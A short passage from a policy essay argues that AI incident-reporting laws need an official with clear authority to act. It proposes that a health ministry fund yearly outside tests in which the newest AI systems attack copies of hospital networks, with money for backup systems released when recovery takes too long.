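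Laws that make companies report incidents also depend on someone in government being able to act on the reports. If nobody has clear authority to order a shutdown, as seemed to be the case in Washington in the summer of 2026, the government may receive a prompt report and still be unable to respond.

A health ministry could avoid some of these problems by measuring its own defences instead of the companies' models. Each year, outside testers could use the newest AI systems to attack copies of several hospital networks and publish how long the staff took to restore them. If more than one hospital in ten needed over a week, a named official would release money that the finance ministry had set aside for backup systems. If a recovery team takes three years to train, the ministry would still have to start training it before the first test rather than wait for a bad result.
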